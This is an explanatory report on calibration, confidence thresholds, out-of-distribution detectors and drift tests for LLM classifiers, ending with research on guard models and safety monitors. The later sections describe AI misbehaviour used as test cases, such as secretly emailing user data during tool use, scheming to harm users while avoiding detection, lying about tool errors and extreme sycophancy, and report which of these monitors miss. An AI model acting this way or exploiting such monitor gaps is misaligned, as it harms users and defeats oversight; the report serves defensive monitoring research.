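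The average effects are small, but individual shifts can have large effects in either direction. Selective risk falls when the shift is towards classes that a model handles well and rises when it is towards difficult classes. The worst of the 200 shifts raised Jev's selective risk by 12 points on FPB and 22 points on HateXplain. For Qwen3.5-4B, Tev1's base model, the worst shift raised it by 35 points on FPB. A bank's selective risk during a particular outage could therefore change by much more than the average.

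More extreme shifts increased Jev's calibration error more than DeBERTa's on all five datasets. On HateXplain, for instance, Jev's error rose by 2.5 points and DeBERTa's by 0.7. But the word-count classifier did worse than Jev on two datasets, so training on the task does not by itself protect a model's calibration.

Training a model specifically to make decisions doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Nimble-9B differs from its base model, Qwen3.5-9B, only by a small set of added parameters. These parameters lowered calibration error by 4.2 points on HWU64 but raised it by 9.6 points on FPB, where macro-F1 also fell by 12 points. Nimble labelled 285 of the 565 neutral news sentences as positive, compared with 159 for the base model. Tev1-4B seemed to gain 10 points of macro-F1 on FPB, but the gain disappeared when both models received a more ordinary prompt.

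### Correction with and without labels

Iqbal and colleagues then tried to correct Jev's probabilities in two ways. The label-free method applied EM with the implicit prior. The labelled method first used the development set to adjust the model's overall confidence and its bias towards each class, then applied EM. For reference, they also applied the formula with the true new frequencies, which an operator would not normally know. The table gives Jev's average calibration error over the 200 shifted versions.

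| Dataset | No correction | EM without labels | True new frequencies | Labelled recalibration and EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 10.7 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| HateXplain | 27.1 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 7.1 |

Recalibrating on labelled data worked far better than adjusting for the new class frequencies, even when those were known exactly, because most of the error was there before the shift. The development sets had 775 examples for FPB and 1,921 for HateXplain. An operator without labels can still gain a little from EM, which in the main tests significantly reduced Jev's calibration error on these two datasets and made no significant difference on the other three.

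Starting EM from the dataset's true old class frequencies raised Jev's error on FPB to 17.2 points, compared with 10.7 with no correction. Jev gave the neutral class an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. When EM starts from 59.5%, this bias has the same effect as a fall in the share of neutral sentences, so EM corrects for a change that never happened. An operator should therefore compare the model's predictions with its own earlier predictions rather than with counts made by staff.

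Temperature scaling, a simpler method that uses labelled data, adjusts a single number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. In tests by Šuppa and Kopčan, a temperature fitted on 400 labelled items cut Jev's calibration error from 20.6 to 4.8 points. But a low average calibration error does not guarantee accurate probabilities near the threshold. If a wrong automatic answer costs a bank 50 times as much as a human check, the bank should automate only when the chance of error is below 1 in 50, which means a threshold of 98%. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports that a single temperature failed for a decision model at such extreme probabilities.

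### How many labels a trained classifier needs

Labels help so much with calibration that an operator may already be collecting them, and might also consider using them to train a classifier. Iqbal and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-large on samples of 100 to 5,000 labels and on the full training sets, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 100, 500 and 2,500 labels. The table shows the range of label counts in which each model's macro-F1 first clearly exceeded Jev's, meaning the 95% confidence interval for its lead was above zero.

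| Dataset | Classes | DeBERTa | Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| FPB | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| TREC-6 | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| HWU64 | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | not clearly, even with 14,939 | 500–2,500, narrowly |

DeBERTa needed few labels on hate speech, where Jev was weak, and many on tasks where Jev was accurate. With CLINC150's full training set, DeBERTa led Jev by 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.8. The number of classes probably matters too, because 2,500 labels provide about 833 examples per class on the three-class tasks but only 17 on CLINC150. The study can't separate the effect of the number of classes from that of Jev's accuracy.

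The figures don't count the labels used to choose the best version of each model. The researchers made that choice using the whole development set, which has 498 to 2,994 examples. When they repeated the experiment with these examples drawn from the budget, DeBERTa's ranges stayed the same, but Qwen only matched Jev on CLINC150.

A classifier with too little training can also be so underconfident that a threshold becomes useless. With 2,500 labels on CLINC150, DeBERTa was right 82% of the time, but its confidence averaged only 32%. At that average, a 90% threshold would send at least 64% of messages to a person. The researchers suspect that their fixed training schedule stopped too early for tasks with so many classes.

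### The right answer was always on the list

The models chose from only 3 to 22 options, which always included the correct label. For the three datasets with few classes, the options were all the labels. For CLINC150 and HWU64, the researchers divided the labels into fixed groups and gave each model only the group containing the correct label. On CLINC150, that group had 18 or 19 of the 150 intents, so the result doesn't show whether DeBERTa would overtake Jev if both had to choose among all 150.

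Jev was less accurate when it had to choose from all 150 intents plus an "out of scope" option. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) report that it correctly classified 92.1% of the requests that fitted an intent, compared with 97.8% when it had to choose only from the right group of intents.

In a real system, an earlier step would have to choose the group. Iqbal and colleagues simulated this step with a simple word-based classifier, which chose the wrong group for 6.2% of CLINC150 requests and 7.0% of HWU64 requests. Every model's accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points. When the group was wrong, none of the offered answers could be right, but Jev's average confidence was still 79% on CLINC150 and 76% on HWU64. DeBERTa's was 42% and 51%, so a confidence threshold would catch more of these errors with DeBERTa than with Jev.

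An explicit "none of these" option helps with this problem. In the test by Deußer and colleagues, Jev chose "out of scope" for 77.6% of the requests that fitted no intent, and 94.1% of its "out of scope" answers were correct.

### Jev's calibration on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev zero-shot on 37 public datasets, using 346,009 requests that cost less than $10 in total. On the 22 datasets where Jev chose one of several options, its calibration error was 2.8 points when they pooled all the answers. But three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, and the average error across datasets was 6.1 points.

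Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets, mostly where its accuracy was low. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.83. On Emotion, a set of short texts with noisy labels, Jev was right 58.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 27.9 points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it was right 98.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.5 points. A confidence threshold is therefore least trustworthy on tasks with low accuracy, which is where an operator most needs one. The open LLM Qwen3.8-27B had an average calibration error of 7.5 points across 33 of the datasets, compared with 7.4 for Jev, so Jev is not unusual in this respect.

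Jev overestimated the probability of rare labels in yes/no questions. On tasks with many labels, such as 28 emotions, it gave "yes" an average probability of 21%, although only 4% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, so it can't account for the fact that a text usually expresses only one or two emotions. Replacing the standard threshold of 0.5 with thresholds chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised the F1 score for detecting unfair contract terms from 0.50 to 0.75.

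The 0.5 threshold was too high for prompt injections. Every text Jev flagged was an injection, but it flagged only half of the injections. It ranked injections above harmless texts 98% of the time, so it could have caught more with a lower threshold. The sample had only 116 texts.

### What selective answering gains

Despite these faults, Jev's confidence can help choose which answers to check. When Deußer and colleagues kept only the more confident half of the answers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% on BANKING77 and from 73.9% to 86.9% on ANLI. On Emotion it rose from 58.5% to 73.3%, so more than a quarter of the answers they kept were still wrong.

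Šuppa and Kopčan tested whether Jev could match the accuracy of the methods in their 24 papers if it answered only when its confidence was above a threshold. They used half of each test set to find the lowest threshold that would very probably beat the published accuracy, checked it on the other half, and repeated this with 50 random splits. When Jev answered every item, it fell short of the published accuracy on six of 13 test sets. With a threshold, it reached that accuracy on three of the six in most splits, while still answering 41 to 87% of the items. No threshold was enough on the other three, where the task is to match cybersecurity reports to attack techniques. The comparison favours Jev, because the published methods had to answer every item and might also have been more accurate if they could skip the hardest ones.

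Rounding caused Jev's score of zero on one of the test sets, in a test of a more elaborate method called conformal prediction. This method returns a set of options that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 99%. It does so by finding a cutoff that would have kept the right option for 99% of a labelled sample. On CLINC150, Jev's rounded probability for the right intent was zero for 1.8% of the sample, so the cutoff had to be zero and every set contained every intent. Microsoft-Decision-1, which does not round this way, narrowed the set to one intent for 84.9% of requests.

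Jev's probabilities also vary when the same request is repeated. Iqbal and colleagues sent each of 500 HateXplain posts to Jev four times. The predicted label stayed the same for 96.4% of the posts, but all the probabilities stayed the same for only 19.4%, and some changed by up to 0.29. A message near the threshold may therefore pass on one attempt and go to a person on the next.

### Why confident errors pass

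A threshold catches only low-confidence answers, and confident errors can be common. On HateXplain, Jev was at least 90% confident about 45.5% of the posts, and nearly a third of those answers were wrong. A model may be confidently wrong when it applies a label by its everyday meaning but the annotators followed a different rule. A threshold also doesn't show the operator that the right option is missing from the list.

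Raising the threshold helps little if the wrong answers above it score about as high as the right ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined free-text answers from two open LLMs, using only those with at least 95% confidence. Discarding the least certain fifth of these raised accuracy by just 3.1 to 5.5 points, even with the best uncertainty measure it tried. Unfamiliar inputs can remove the benefit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that, on satellite images, the gain from withholding the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero as the images became more degraded, and turned negative for the most overconfident models.

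*SHIFT-JEV* tries to handle changing conditions by setting a separate threshold for each known type of input, each with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. It uses a stricter threshold for unknown types and after an alarm. The guarantees depend on labelled examples of each known type.

When staff see only the messages the model is unsure about, the new labels are also misleading, because they leave out the model's confident errors. Iqbal and colleagues advise operators to recheck thresholds on current traffic. The bank would do this by having staff label a random sample of the messages the model was confident about, including some from after the outage began.

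## Detectors for inputs unlike the training data

A confidence threshold misses errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can catch some of them because it does not rely on the classifier's confidence.

Detectors built on LLMs recognise a complete change of subject almost perfectly. They do worse on new inputs that resemble the training data, although larger or fine-tuned models narrow the gap. In tests on seven kinds of failure absent from training, detectors helped guard models catch more failures, but more than half still went undetected.

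### What the detectors measure

Some detectors use a language model trained on the reference data. The model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of n tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Less predictable text has higher perplexity, which is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5. The online shop could fine-tune a small language model on last year's messages and flag new ones with unusually high perplexity. But perplexity is an average, so a few odd words hardly affect it. In a 100-token message, lowering one token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 raises perplexity only from 2 to 2.13.

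Perplexity also depends on how predictable a text is in general. A rambling complaint about a late parcel may score higher than a short, formulaic job application. A likelihood ratio reduces this problem by comparing two models:

$$\text{LR}(x) = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Here p_tuned is the probability from a model fine-tuned on the reference data, and p_base is the same model's probability before fine-tuning. Clumsy wording lowers both, so its effect mostly cancels out in the ratio. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the reference data, so a low ratio is a sign of unfamiliar text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) tests such scores with LLaMA and Mistral models.

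Other detectors use the distance between internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model makes from texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, and a detector can use the closest match in the reference data:

$$s(z) = -\max_{j} \frac{z \cdot z_j}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_j \rVert}$$

z is the representation of the new message and z_j is that of reference message j. The minus sign makes the score higher for more unusual messages.

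Mahalanobis distance uses the overall shape of the reference data instead of single messages:

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

μ is the average representation. Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each number varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers, one for a message's length and one for how much product detail it contains, both measured from the average. Longer messages usually contain more detail, so the two numbers rise together:

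$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\4 & 5\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix}5 & -4\\-4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Message A, at (3, 3), is long and detailed. Message B, at (3, −3), is long but contains little detail. Both are 4.24 units from the average in a straight line. Their Mahalanobis distances are very different:

$$d(A) = \sqrt{\tfrac{45 - 72 + 45}{9}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41, \qquad d(B) = \sqrt{\tfrac{45 + 72 + 45}{9}} = \sqrt{18} \approx 4.24$$

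Neither number is extreme in either message, but B's combination is rare among ordinary messages. If the reference messages follow a normal distribution, 37% of them are at least as far from the average as A, and about 1 in 8,000 are at least as far as B. Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no simple meaning.

A detector can also use disagreement among several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models should agree on familiar messages, where the training data determines the answer, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. The score can be the spread of their answers or the highest alarm score from any one model. The method works only if the models actually differ, and it requires running every message through all of them.

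Each of these scores needs a threshold, and operators usually set it so that 95% or 99% of the reference messages fall below it. A 95% threshold raises about 50 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary messages. When operators score a reference message to set the threshold, they have to exclude it from the comparison data, or it will match itself perfectly.

### Model size and closely related topics

*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* tested these scores on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. In an easy test, film reviews were the familiar data and the unfamiliar texts came from other datasets, such as collections of factual questions. In two harder tests, one on CLINC150's banking intents and one on its travel intents, half of the intents were familiar and the other half were not. In the banking test, a detector might have to tell a request to transfer money from a question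 about an account balance.

The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts that the cosine detector missed when its threshold flagged 5% of the familiar ones. Fine-tuning used labelled examples of the familiar classes only.

| Model | Film reviews against other datasets | Banking intents | Travel intents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.6 | 58.7 | 73.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.5 | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.9 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
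| LLaMA 65B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 7.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned | 0.5 | 14.7 | 4.9 |

Model size made no difference on the easy test, where even the smallest model missed fewer than 1 in 100 unfamiliar requests, but it made a large difference on related intents, mostly between 30 and 65 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the smallest model helped even more than using one nine times larger. Ten examples per intent were almost enough, with 15.7% of unfamiliar requests missed in banking and 7.8% in travel. Fine-tuning draws requests with the same intent into tighter groups, so unfamiliar requests are more likely to fall between them.

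The model's confidence was a worse detector. After fine-tuning, a threshold on the highest label probability missed 26.9% of the unfamiliar banking requests, while cosine similarity missed 14.7%. The model's internal representation therefore contains information about unfamiliarity that its confidence does not reflect.

LLaMA was also a better basis for a detector than RoBERTa-large, a typical specialised classifier. With both models fine-tuned on the banking intents, the cosine detector scored an unfamiliar request higher than a familiar one 96% of the time with LLaMA and 79% with RoBERTa. The researchers attribute this gap to how each model's representations are spread out. Across CLINC150, the average cosine similarity between two sentence representations was 0.999 for RoBERTa and 0.47 for LLaMA. Nearly all of RoBERTa's representations therefore pointed in the same direction, and cosine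 similarity could barely separate them. RoBERTa mistook most questions such as "what are my bills this month" for questions about a bank balance. LLaMA usually avoided this error but still made it with "what is the balance on my bills".

Technical choices can weaken a detector without affecting the classifier much. Replacing LLaMA's text output with a layer that can output only the listed classes, a common way to build a classifier, made detection worse. Storing the parameters with 8 bits each also lowered the detector's ability to rank unfamiliar texts above familiar ones, from 99% to 96% on the easy test. An operator who compresses or retrains a classifier should therefore retest its detector.

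### A small detector against GPT-4

A stronger model is not always a better detector, because it may lack information about what is normal for a particular system. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) compared an embedding detector with GPT-4 on text descriptions of what a warehouse robot, a self-driving taxi and an air taxi might observe. For the air taxi, a flying bird was normal but a large swarming flock was an anomaly.

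The detector compared each description's representation with the most similar representations of stored normal scenes. Its threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores of those normal scenes. GPT-4 received a prompt about the task and labelled each scene normal or anomalous, either immediately or after reasoning about each object.

Once the store covered enough of the normal objects, the detector was clearly more accurate than GPT-4 in either mode, even when built on a small model such as MPNet. MPNet has 110 million parameters and often did better than larger embedding models. It took 0.028 seconds per scene on a computer small enough for a drone to carry, while GPT-4 with reasoning, which the drone had to reach over the internet, took 18.88 seconds.

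The detector had a record of what the robot normally encountered, while GPT-4 did not, because the researchers considered its prompt too short to hold one. They defined an anomaly as a departure from the robot's past experience, so GPT-4 lacked information the task depended on. The result therefore does not show that a small model judges scenes better than GPT-4. A model that accepts longer prompts could be given much more of that record.

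GPT-4 was more useful for deciding whether an anomaly mattered. For the air taxi, a nearby fighter jet was a reason to abandon the flight plan, while an airliner on a known route was not. With reasoning, GPT-4 called for a safety manoeuvre in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2 7B did so in 52% and 46% respectively, which is close to guessing.

Sinha and colleagues therefore had the detector check every scene and GPT-4 examine only the flagged ones. In the online shop, an LLM could forward a flagged complaint about a late sofa to the delivery department. The LLM could not correct anything the detector missed.

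### Requests outside every listed intent

Researchers have studied inputs that fit no listed class, such as the job application, mostly in assistants that sort requests by intent. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), which introduced CLINC150, reported that every method it tested had trouble recognising requests outside the list. Training on examples of such requests helped, but those examples are expensive to collect.

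Sali and Toraman (2025), in *Navigating the Unknown*, removed half of the intents from each dataset's list and tested whether a system could classify requests for the remaining intents and reject requests for the removed ones. Their baseline was a small encoder with a classification layer trained on labelled examples. This baseline rejected a request if its confidence in the classification was below 0.9. They also gave GPT-4o the list of intents plus a "fallback" option, with and without examples.

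Their own method combines the two. The small classifier proposes an intent, and GPT-4o then receives up to 45 examples of that intent and decides whether the request belongs with them, so it doesn't have to choose among 75 intents. The table gives macro-F1 over all the remaining intents and the rejected class, and the percentage of unlisted requests that each method rejected.

| Method | CLINC150, macro-F1 | CLINC150, rejected | BANKING77, macro-F1 | BANKING77, rejected |
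|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier with threshold | 82.4 | 56.0 | 76.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-4o, intent names only | 83.7 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4o, up to 45 examples per intent | 91.6 | 85.6 | 78.4 | 53.9 |
| Combined, neutral prompt | 95.7 | 96.8 | 83.2 | 62.7 |
| Combined, sceptical prompt | 91.4 | 99.4 | 86.3 | 84.0 |

The small classifier was about as good as GPT-4o at sorting requests that fitted the list, but it was weak at rejecting those that didn't. On CLINC150, it was at least 90% confident about 44% of the requests that fitted no remaining intent. The combined method corrected most of these errors. A more sceptical prompt raised the rejection rate further, but it also led to more valid requests being rejected.

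BANKING77 was harder, probably in part because some of its labels are wrong or overlap. The combined method's best scores were 81 to 86 on three datasets that came from real banking, insurance and telecoms services and had far fewer examples per intent. On the banking dataset of the three, GPT-4o with examples did slightly better (86.8 against 86.1).

Šuppa and Kopčan tested Jev on a reconstruction of the CLINC150 test, where it scored 86.0. The combined method scored 95.7, but its classifier had 100 labelled examples of each intent and Jev had none. A fairer comparison is with GPT-4o using only intent names, which scored 83.7. The 2.3-point difference is uncertain because the test items were not exactly the same.

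The combined method depends little on which LLM does the checking. It scored 95.0 on CLINC150 with Llama 3.1 70B and 94.7 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although these models scored only 72.6 and 74.9 when they had to choose from the whole list by name. Long lists also affected it less. As the number of listed intents grew from 37 to 112, the combined method's rejection rate fell from 98% to 95%, while GPT-4o's fell from 87% to 79% when it was given only the intent names.

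Checking every request with an LLM costs money, so *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) proposes sending it only the requests that the first classifier is uncertain about. The saving is worth less if the first classifier is often confidently wrong, because those errors never reach the LLM. For instance, routing by the small classifier's 0.9 threshold would keep 44% of unlisted CLINC150 requests from reaching the LLM. *Beyond the Known* instead trains an LLM to classify against subsets of the known labels, so that it does not assign a known label to every text.

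### Small guard classifiers on new kinds of attack

Guard models have the same weakness, since they are also classifiers with their own training data. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model produce harmful content. Several were small enough to run on ordinary processors and relied mainly on the frequency of words and letter sequences.

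When training and test prompts came from the same nine sources, the best small classifier was within 1 point of F1 of a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, at about a fifth of the deployment cost. When the small classifiers were trained on four sources and tested on the other five, all of them had an F1 below 0.43, and 72% of the unfamiliar attacks received a confident "benign" label.

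A classifier based on word frequencies learns almost nothing about words that are absent from its training data. If an attack uses new vocabulary, the classifier finds little in it that it associates with attacks, so it treats the prompt as harmless rather than uncertain. This undermined the researchers' three-stage system, in which a small classifier passes only the prompts it is unsure about to a larger model. Only 20% of the prompts from new sources reached the larger model. A detector that counted unfamiliar words could have sent it more of them.

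But the F1 scores for this test are misleading, because 97% of its 3,296 prompts are attacks. A classifier that catches 28% of the attacks has an F1 of 0.44 if it flags none of the roughly 100 harmless prompts, and 0.43 if it flags all of them. F1 therefore barely reflects false alarms here, and these matter greatly in a service where most prompts are harmless.

Trivial rules also do well on such a test. Labelling every prompt an attack gives a precision of 0.97, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.98. Flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.66, which is higher than the 0.573 that the three-stage system reached after its larger model had examined the uncertain prompts. The system may still be far better than a coin, which would block half of all harmless prompts, but we can't tell from F1. Each false alarm changes the false positive rate by one percentage point, so the test also has too few harmless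 prompts to measure a low rate well.

### How MOOD tests for unforeseen failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests whether guard models detect types of bad behaviour absent from their training data, and whether OOD detectors help.

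Existing guard models are unsuitable for such a test because their developers trained them on huge collections of unsafe conversations, so an outsider can't tell which failures are new to them. Even if researchers found new ones, developers would probably add them to the next version's training data. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, chosen to exclude certain known failures. They could then use those failures as stand-ins for unforeseen ones.

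The seven omitted types are:

- Jailbreaks, for example a harmful request written in a simple code.
- False claims about tools, such as telling a user that a playlist exists after the software returned an error.
- Hidden tool use, such as answering a question about prime numbers while secretly emailing the user's data to someone.
- Insecure code, which works but leaves a security hole.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user and avoid detection.
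- Extreme sycophancy, in which the assistant showers the user with praise instead of giving an honest answer.
- Controlling behaviour, in which the assistant nudges the user towards harmful choices.

In the first four types, the prompts differ from those in training. In the others, only the assistant's response is unusual.

To check the separation, the researchers had an LLM look for each type in samples of the training data. For most types it reported matches in less than 1% of conversations, but for controlling behaviour it reported them in 7.8%. The researchers attribute most matches to the LLM's mistakes. The models had probably read about such behaviour in pretraining, so "unseen" here means absent from safety training.

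For every monitor, Feng and colleagues set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar, safe conversations, then measured the share of each failure type above it. They combined a guard model with a detector by adding their scores:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

λ sets the weight of the detector. They chose the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and used none of the unseen failures to choose it. One detector measured the perplexity of the conversation with a model trained on safe conversations. Another measured Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's own representation.

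### What the detectors caught and missed

The table shows recall in per cent for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B.

| Failure type | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
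| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling behaviour | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven unseen types | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

In the paper's main result, detectors raised average recall from 39% to 45%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, on which every version scored about 91%. On the seven unseen types alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, a slightly larger gain, but the monitors still missed about three in five failures.

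Results also varied widely around the averages. The detectors helped substantially with jailbreaks and scheming, and somewhat with sycophancy and controlling behaviour. They helped very little with the two types involving tools or with insecure code, where even the best combination in the table missed more than 91% of cases. Several of these results are no better than the 1% that a monitor flagging conversations at random would catch.

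Perplexity worked well on sycophancy because gushing language contains many improbable tokens. When an assistant lies about an error message, only a few words are out of place, and they barely affect the average. Mahalanobis distance did a little better on these cases. In a plot of a larger guard model's representations, familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Conversations involving tools or code lay well away from that line, and the detector gave the largest relative improvement on them, though from a baseline near zero.

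Disagreement among guard models did not help. An ensemble of five averaged 29.5% on the unseen types, slightly below a single model, because all five gave nearly the same scores.

Feng and colleagues also trained models to follow general instructions and asked them to rate each conversation against written rules. The Gemma 2 9B version detected 14.7% of the hidden tool use, more than any other monitor based on that model, but detected an average of only 14% across the unseen types. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, so the threshold for flagging a conversation had to be strict. The study's models all have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so these results are weak evidence of how well the strongest LLMs would work as monitors.

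The benefit of a detector depends on how many false alarms an operator will accept. Detectors added 1 to 2 points to the average across all eight sets at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 4 to 12 points at 2%. These figures are approximate, because the results they come from differ from the main results by up to 1.7 points at the 1% rate.

### Detectors compared with larger guard models and more training data

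Feng and colleagues report that, in one of the two model families they tested, adding detectors to a small guard model improved recall on unseen types more than making the model 20 times larger. The table gives average recall on the seven unseen types, in per cent.

| Family | Small guard model | Small guard model with both detectors | Large guard model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 32B) | 21.5 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
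| Gemma 2 (2B and 27B) | 21.4 | 27.4 | 32.9 |

For Qwen2.5, detectors added 8.4 points and the larger model added 7.0. The small model with detectors led mainly because of scheming, where the small guard model beat the large one even without detectors. For Gemma 2, the larger model added nearly twice as many points as detectors did, although it has only about 13 times as many parameters as the small one. Detectors therefore improve results with little compute, but they can't reliably replace a better guard model. They also improved the large models, by 7.5 points on all eight sets for Qwen2.5 but by only 0.4 for Gemma 2.

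Training on more kinds of failure helped more than either detector. The researchers trained the Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven unseen types and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each type. Average recall was 52%, compared with 31% for the original guard model and 39% with both detectors. Recall rose from 37% to 82% on scheming and from 3% to 41% on hidden tool use, but only to 2% on insecure code.

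Part of this gain came from similarities among the test sets, since a guard model that has seen one kind of deception with tools is better prepared for another. To estimate how much, Feng and colleagues trained separate guard models on one extra type of failure each and counted a failure as caught if any model flagged it. This caught 47% of failures, though combining six models can also raise up to six times as many false alarms. They conclude that varied training data helps with some new failures and not others. This approach also requires examples of enough other failures, whereas a detector needs only ordinary data.

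### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure how often detectors flag harmless but unfamiliar conversations, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the safety training data. The Gemma 2 9B guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance, and 97.8% with both.

The 1% false positive rate in the main results therefore applies only to familiar conversations. If 2% of otherwise familiar safe conversations were in Swahili, a monitor using both detectors would flag about 2.9% of all safe conversations, nearly three times the intended rate, and most of these false alarms would affect Swahili speakers.

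This problem was easy to fix. After the researchers added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6% of the other safe Swahili conversations, and average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8%. But someone first has to review the alarms and decide that they are harmless, and repeat this for each new language, product or writing style. Once Swahili counts as familiar, the language alone no longer triggers an alarm, so the system relies more on the guard model to recognise harmful Swahili conversations.

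## Detecting drift in a deployed classifier without labels

An out-of-distribution detector scores one message at a time. A drift test compares two periods, so it can detect a change even when no single message looks unusual. The test needs no labels, but without them it can't measure how many answers are wrong.

In a 2026 experiment on safety classifiers, a simple drift test usually raised an alarm within about 40 messages of a sudden change. However, the test mostly detected an increase in harmful prompts rather than a loss of accuracy.

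### Why falling accuracy goes unnoticed

If the online shop's classifier fell from 95% to 80% accuracy, it would still return a department and a probability for every message. The shop would learn of a mistake only if staff in the wrong department sent the message back. In a single-author preprint, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) notes that correct labels for safety classifiers typically don't arrive in real time, so a periodic check may find a problem only after days or weeks.

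In *LLM-as-classifier*, You, Parisi and colleagues (2025) at Google propose monitoring the outputs instead. If a deployed LLM's classifications change enough, developers go back and revise the prompt. This is useful only if a change in outputs is a good sign of a change in accuracy.

### Comparing outputs from two periods

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of testing whether old and new inputs come from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw images, which contain thousands of numbers, so the researchers first reduced each image to a few. The best reduction was the classifier's own probability for each class. They tested each class's probabilities separately and used a stricter significance level to allow for the number of tests.

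Across many simulated shifts in two image collections, this method detected 47% of shifts from 100 new images, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Using only the predicted labels lowered the rates to 22%, 46% and 57%, so an operator should save the probabilities as well. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were detected less often, 25% of the time from 100 images and 54% from 1,000.

Some of the detected shifts were harmless. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognise objects photographed from one side and then received photographs from the other. The drift test found a clear difference, but accuracy did not fall. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training another model to tell old inputs from new ones, labelling the inputs it most confidently identifies as new, and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on those. This still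 requires some labels, but far fewer than checking every input.

The method assumes that a harmful change will alter the distribution of outputs. Inputs can change while the outputs stay the same, but the researchers think this is unlikely without an attacker, and they do not offer the method as a defence against attacks.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to estimate accuracy itself. Their method finds a confidence level t on old, labelled data and applies it to new, unlabelled data:

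$$P_{\text{old}}(s(x) < t) = \text{error}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \text{estimated error}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t)$$

Here s(x) is the classifier's confidence in its answer to message x. If the shop's classifier was right on 90% of last year's messages, the shop finds the confidence that 90% of those messages exceeded, say 0.62. If only 84% of this month's messages exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 84%. The method assumes only that the number of messages below 0.62 will keep matching the number of errors, so those messages need not be the misclassified ones.

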